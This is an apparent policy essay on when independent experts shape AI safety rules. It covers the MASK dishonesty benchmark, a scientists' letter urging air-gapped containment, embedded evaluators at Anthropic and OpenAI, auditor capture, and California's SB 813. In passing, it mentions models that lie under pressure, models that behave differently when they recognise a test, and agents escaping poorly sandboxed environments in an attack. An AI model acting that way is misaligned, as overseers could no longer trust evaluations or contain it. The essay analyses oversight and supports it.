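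At least one public benchmark has been written into a safety framework. MASK, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. xAI's August 2025 framework made a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK a condition for deployment. The benchmark's effect on the framework was specific and easy to trace, but it came partly through the company, since Dan Hendrycks, who co-authored MASK, was also a safety adviser to xAI. xAI dropped the numerical limit in June 2026, in the revision it never publicly explained.

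### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report after Britain's AI summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the second full edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. Neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy.

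This restraint probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same summary of the science. It also makes a report's influence very difficult to trace, because there are no recommended rules to compare with the laws that legislatures adopt. The UN Panel, which is also meant to inform policy without prescribing it, will face the same problem.

The report has closer ties to governments than a university study would. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update between the two editions, lists a secretariat shared by Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The British state also owns the copyright. Governments that pay for a report are more likely to read it, but they can withdraw their support. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting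 the first.

Some of the report's content has reached other documents. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, takes its definition of artificial general intelligence from that report. The term means, roughly, a possible future AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. But the definition did not reach the law itself, SB 53, which doesn't use the term.

Bengio himself is a more important connection. Besides chairing the report, he helped to draft the EU Code, reviewed the California draft and co-chairs the UN Panel. If an idea appears in all four places, the report may have spread it, or Bengio may have introduced it each time himself. A list of matching passages would therefore overstate how much the report adds to his influence.

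### Two letters from scientists

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, the body would write containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. Until it exists, the scientists wanted developers to keep such models "air-gapped", or physically disconnected from outside networks, when they first test them. They argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

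David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, helped draft the letter. He told BetaKit that the drafters first consulted people in both AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). This may be why the letter includes a measure as concrete as an air gap, which an engineer can verify by checking for a network connection.

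If governments create an international body, it will be hard to show that the letter was the cause, because the idea was already circulating. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a "technology stability board" with other G7 ministers in September. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had also proposed an international standards body, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A compulsory air gap or a public registry of incidents would be better evidence of the letter's influence, because those requests are more specific.

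Reuters reported the letter alongside two government positions, but both came before it. Four days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, and two days before it, the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The letter may still reach officials through its signatories, who include the two leaders of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme and Gillian Hadfield, a member of the Canadian prime minister's AI advisory council.

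Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Reuters did not say why, but reported his view that the recent incidents reflect engineering failures more than existential danger. Twelve days before the letter, Forlini (2026) interviewed him about the incidents for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. El Destape's *Está delirando* summarises his argument that OpenAI's agents did what people had designed them to do, in an environment that people had failed to isolate properly.

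That is surprisingly close to the letter, which also blamed "insufficiently sandboxed environments" and asked for better isolation. Somebody could accept LeCun's whole account of the Hugging Face attack and still want every developer to use an air gap. The sharper disagreement may be about regulation, since LeCun worries that large technology companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. He has an interest here, because he left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, but his concern is fair. An international body that relied on the largest developers for its expertise could easily end up writing standards that suited them.

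A less famous letter, published in September 2026, had a narrower purpose. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts asked all frontier AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The experts also listed the conditions that would make such an evaluation credible:

- The evaluators are meaningfully independent and have full editorial control.
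- No payment depends on what they find.
- They have the same access as senior employees, for the purposes of the assessment.
- The company cannot retaliate against them.

Outsiders can compare an actual agreement with these conditions. When METR studied Anthropic's research, for example, Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information. One could argue that METR therefore lacked full editorial control, or that controlling its conclusions was enough, even if it couldn't publish all the evidence. The letter would be more useful if it specified whether full editorial control allows such redactions.

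### What changed, and for whom

| Work | Specific addressee | Text or practice that changed | Would it probably have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Report | Governor and legislature of California | SB 53, especially its reliance on disclosure | Some provisions yes, the law as a whole probably not |
| AI Safety Index | Nine named companies | Answers to its survey | No, but no safety rule is known to have changed |
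| Midas Project | The company that made the edit | Anthropic's account of its 2023 commitments | Probably not |
| Safety benchmarks | Usually none | xAI's limit on dishonesty, later removed | Unclear, since an author advised xAI |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments in general | A definition in the California Report | Unclear |
| October 2026 letter | Governments and developers in general | None known | Too early to tell |

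Addressing experts' work to someone specific helps but is not enough. FLI names nine companies and tells each one where it fell short, yet the companies have left their rules much the same or loosened them. In two other cases, the experts' work arrived when somebody had to respond. Newsom had asked for the California Report and needed a position on a bill coming to his desk. Anthropic had to answer a reporter's question about a page it had just edited.

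The table also favours small, quick changes, because a sentence on a website is much easier to trace than a shift in what officials consider normal, even if the shift matters more in the end.

### Does influence on debate come first?

Defenders of open letters and consensus reports can argue that expert influence usually begins with such documents, because legislators rarely adopt an idea they have never heard of. On this view, it is unreasonable to expect a letter published in October to have changed a rule by December.

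An expert report that makes no policy recommendations can still lead quickly to a proposed rule, as happened with tobacco. In January 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report by an outside committee, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee had been asked to judge the evidence and left the remedy to others. A week later, the Federal Trade Commission proposed requiring health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements.

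But Congress then replaced the Commission's rule with a 1965 Act that required packets to warn only that smoking "may be hazardous" and barred the Commission for several years from requiring any warning in advertisements. Cigarette companies had lobbied for a federal law that would pre-empt stricter rules, and they had a good deal of success in changing the text even though the scientists had influenced the debate.

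Something similar could happen with AI containment. In the autumn of 2026, scientists, ministers and company heads all expressed support for some kind of international body. Earlier letters by Hinton and Bengio may have helped to make the idea respectable, though the summer's attacks alone would have done much to make it so. Meanwhile, the companies were planning their own standards body. If governments adopted that one, they would have accepted the scientists' case for having a body but not their view of who should write its standards.

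The reply also needs a time limit, because without one no failure could count against it. The EU Code is due for review by mid-2027, and SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. If neither those revisions nor any new international agreement includes an air gap, a public registry or something similar, it will be fair to say that the October letter changed little beyond what people talked about.

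## Conditions under which independent experts have influence

The California Report helped to shape a law, while the AI Safety Index has changed little beyond which companies answer its survey. Both drew on well-known specialists, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. Six features of the experts' position might:

1. Evidence: the experts can examine the models and records that bear on their question, and the company under review doesn't select what they see.
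2. Protection: the company cannot punish them for a finding, for example by suing them, closing their accounts or ending their access.
3. Outside money and selection: nobody under review chooses or pays the experts, and the experts disclose their interests.
4. An obliged reader: a named official, court or company has to respond to the work and give reasons.
5. Agreement: enough of the experts give the same answer to the question that this reader must decide.
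6. Standing capacity: the experts go on working after their first text, keep pace with the practices they judge, and include people versed in both law and engineering.

The table applies these conditions to five cases. For JTC 21, the entries concern the members who don't work for industry.

| | EU Code | California Report | AI Safety Index | JTC 21 | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No | No | No | No | No |
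| Protection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outside money and selection | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Obliged reader | Yes | In practice | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowly | Unclear |
| Standing capacity | No | No | Partly | Yes, but late | Partly |
| Effect on a norm | External evaluation by default | SB 53's reliance on disclosure | No safety rule known | Corrected wording in standards | None known yet |

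None of the five groups could demand a company's records, so they worked from published research and whatever companies chose to tell them. Governor Newsom had no formal duty to read the California Report, but in practice he was obliged to because he had commissioned it.

Of the six conditions, only an obliged reader was present in all three cases that changed a norm and absent from the two that did not. Five cases can suggest that a condition matters but cannot prove it. If each condition had been present in three of the five cases, picked at random, any one condition would have a one in ten chance of matching the three successes exactly, and the chance that at least one of the six would match is about 47 percent. The match may also have a common cause, because a government that wants a new rule is more likely both to commission experts and to use what they write.

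### Influence without the conditions, and failure despite them

The EU Code and SB 53 show that experts can influence general rules without seeing secret evidence. For example, they can propose that outsiders evaluate a company's models without seeing its test records. But experts do need such evidence to judge a particular model. METR could assess Anthropic's automated-research threshold only because it saw internal data. Evidence that companies select can also give experts the wrong kind of influence, as it did for the hygienists who relied on manufacturers' data.

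Experts have also had influence without protection. The Midas Project had no protection from companies' lawyers when it got Anthropic to amend a web page, and OpenAI later subpoenaed the project. The main harm of retaliation is probably the research that people decide not to start, which case studies can't count.

Independent funding and selection of experts make their advice more trustworthy, but no harder for a company to ignore. The AI Safety Index is more independent in these ways than JTC 21, yet outsiders in JTC 21 corrected the wording of standards, while the Index is not known to have changed any safety rule. Close ties to a company can even help an expert gain influence, as they probably did for Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, which adopted his benchmark.

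The closest thing to a necessary condition is a reader who is obliged to consider the experts' work, though the obligation need not be legal. Anthropic had no legal duty to explain its deleted commitments, but a reporter's questions put it under pressure to do so. Even a formal duty can achieve little if the reader does not have to mention the experts' work, as at the International Court of Justice.

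Experts can disagree about many things and still guide a decision. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the California Report, had opposed SB 1047, while Yoshua Bengio, who reviewed the draft, had supported it. They could still agree that companies should disclose more. Agreement alone has not been enough. About 400 scientists asked for air gaps in October 2026, and no government is known to have required them since.

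The Code's chairs and the California Report each influenced a text, but no standing body existed to continue their work. This weakened the chairs more, because officials and companies took over interpreting the Code when the drafting ended. JTC 21 is a standing committee, but it missed its deadline.

### What standards bodies can and cannot do

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, helps explain why a standing committee can still fall behind. They interviewed 50 people about standards for reducing unfair bias in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The interviewees write AI standards, use them or work for organisations that produce competing documents.

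The interviewees said the international standards bodies have strong reputations, careful procedures and members from many countries. But an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write, while Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect in less than five months of 2026. Even the faster procedures are slow compared with AI development, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture easier.

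Participation also takes a lot of time. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, which is half the length of a three-year research grant. Another said that technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Efforts to include more people brought in newcomers who could attend only some meetings and who reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

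Standards bodies also struggle with disagreements about values, because their procedures require members to argue on technical grounds. US employment regulators, for example, use a "four-fifths rule". If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply, hiring fewer than 40 of every 100 women may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that deploying a system built to that rule would be illegal in Britain. Engineers cannot determine by calculation which country's idea of fairness is right.

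Some of the most important companies barely take part in the traditional standards bodies. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent and said that such companies prefer more agile institutions. An academic who wins an argument at ISO may therefore have little effect on them.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies should standardise well-established matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leave detailed specifications for testing new models to industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. This is a sensible response to the problem of speed. But a specification for a dangerous-capability test can determine whether a company may release a model, and an industry consortium does not meet the condition that experts be funded and chosen from outside the industry. Government institutes seem safer partners in this respect. Roberts and Ziosi also recommend giving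 academics small, continuing grants and credit for standards work similar to what they get for citations.

The interviewers sought varied opinions rather than a representative sample. Fairness is also an unusually contested subject, so a committee might agree sooner on how to protect a model's weights from theft.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that researchers who follow stated rules won't be punished for testing a model. Researchers want this protection because companies' terms of service often forbid what a safety test requires, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who work in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts.

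Under a safe harbour, researchers select themselves and find their own funding. They see only what an ordinary customer can see, and they can publish what they like if they follow the rules on notifying the company. No one has to respond to their findings. A safe harbour therefore protects researchers but does little to meet the other conditions.

A safe harbour would still take few resources to provide, and it would help academics who have no relationship with a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that safe harbours should protect only those who follow established good practice, so that a careless or malicious intruder can't claim to be doing research. California's legislators left this protection out of SB 53 in 2025, and the audit law they passed in 2026, SB 813, doesn't add it. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not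 to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Customers can test only what a company has released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a test just before release comes too late, and could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells evaluation services, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

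The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

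These terms are better than those Anthropic gives its other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic selects all of these evaluators. It says that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet one of them is Accenture, which announced a partnership in December 2025 to help its clients adopt Claude. The income may hardly matter to a company of Accenture's size, but an outsider can't easily tell. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is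 deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A university group with a $200,000 grant could have paid for only half of this.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the agreements are a step towards fulfilling it.

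By December 2026, embedded evaluation existed at both companies, in a fuller form at Anthropic. Of these arrangements, it comes closest to meeting the evidence condition. Protection is weaker, because the companies set up the programmes voluntarily and could let them lapse. No evaluator can stop a release, and Anthropic's own officials still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whatever METR reports.

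### A profession of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to turn such arrangements into a profession. Auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. For this they would need access to training records, information on how computing power is allocated, the models' internal workings and interviews with staff.

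Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can establish. The lowest level is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for advanced AI generally. They want the leading developers to soon reach the next level, at which auditors use more non-public information and trust the company's statements less. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to do this.

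Audit conclusions would also expire. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's monitoring catches most attempts to misuse a model, and in April the company connects the model to new tools. The March conclusion would lapse automatically if it had assumed the old tools. An auditor working this way needs staff all year, which is part of the standing capacity that the Code's chairs lacked.

Under the proposal, the company would still have a role in hiring and paying its auditor, with safeguards meant to limit the damage. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The public might see only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and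 sometimes a regulator would get the full version.

A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of US public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. No such body existed for AI by December 2026. The companies' planned Standards Authority would also certify auditors, but without a public supervisor.

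The 48 listed authors include Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Rishi Bommasani, who all helped to draft the EU Code, and staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits spread. Being listed doesn't mean an author endorses every claim. Still, the agreement is among a fairly small circle of people.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed giving private experts more power in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Their system has four steps:

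1. The government sets an outcome that developers must achieve.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must buy regulation from one of them and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

For example, a state might require that attempts to get weapons advice from a model succeed less than one time in 1,000. One private regulator could hire people to attack the model every week, and another could monitor its use continuously. If both met the target, developers would favour the cheaper method, and competition between regulators would produce better methods than officials could devise alone.

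The developer selects and pays its regulator, and the regulator decides what it needs to see. The developer must obey the regulator, so the system would give experts a reader who has to act on their findings, which most experts lack. The licence terms would determine what the public sees. The weakness is that developers may prefer the most lenient regulator, and the government can catch a lenient one only if it can measure the outcome. It can count successful attempts to get weapons advice in a test, but it can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging a regulator.

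### California's audit laws

California adopted a much milder scheme, SB 813, in September 2026. Legislators had dropped compulsory audits from an earlier bill, SB 53, the year before to meet opponents' objections, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency designates as experts in assessing AI risk, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies don't have to use one, but those that do may choose their auditor and pay it market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

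Under SB 813, the designated auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to publish what they find about a company. If they redact an annual report, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could use a good audit to show that it took care. A lawyer for the injured person could use published research to argue that the auditor's methods were poor, which gives academics another way to influence court cases.

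AB 1405, the companion law, governs who may audit compliance with California law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors must register from 1 January 2029. They may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. Anyone who was responsible at the company for what is being audited must wait 12 months before taking part in the audit. METR helped Anthropic with its first safety policy, so someone may eventually have to decide how much advice makes a policy an auditor's own work.

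Neither scheme was operating in December 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) moved the main deadlines earlier, so officials must publish the criteria for designation by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027.

The same order asked for recommendations on stronger rules. Officials consulted four experts, including Hadfield, and the resulting proposal resembles hers with more state control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a system in which the state would set baseline standards, and licensed auditors would turn them into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign auditors to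 companies. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

If legislators adopted all of this, California would give experts evidence, much of the protection they need, independent selection and someone obliged to read their work. But the recommendations have no legal force, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California Report and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the recommendations on the company's behalf. His move illustrates why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to wait before moving to industry as well as after leaving it, though it doesn't show that he wrote the report with a job in mind.

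### Objections

One objection to giving these experts influence is that nobody elected them. It has less force against the four California advisers, whose ideas need a vote in the legislature, than against a private regulator whose rules a company must obey. Developers' executives, who make most of these decisions now, are also unelected, but replacing one unelected group with another doesn't answer the objection. Elected officials could answer much of it by deciding how much risk is acceptable and leaving experts to judge whether a company has stayed within that level. SB 53 instead lets each company choose its thresholds, so an expert who interprets a vague threshold makes part of a decision that legislators avoided.

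Companies can also capture their auditors. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. There is good evidence that changing who selects and pays auditors helps. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory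 met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment supports California's idea of having officials assign auditors, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the assignment itself mattered. AI would be harder to audit this way than chimney smoke, which an engineer can measure again, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Random assignment also achieves little while the same few organisations work for all the leading companies.

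Security justifies some secrecy. A published method for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers, and every outsider with a company laptop is another person a spy could target. Neither concern justifies hiding how many incidents a company had or whether a model crossed a threshold. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material the company cannot share directly. This is risky because if the company's own model writes the summary, the company is again selecting the evidence.
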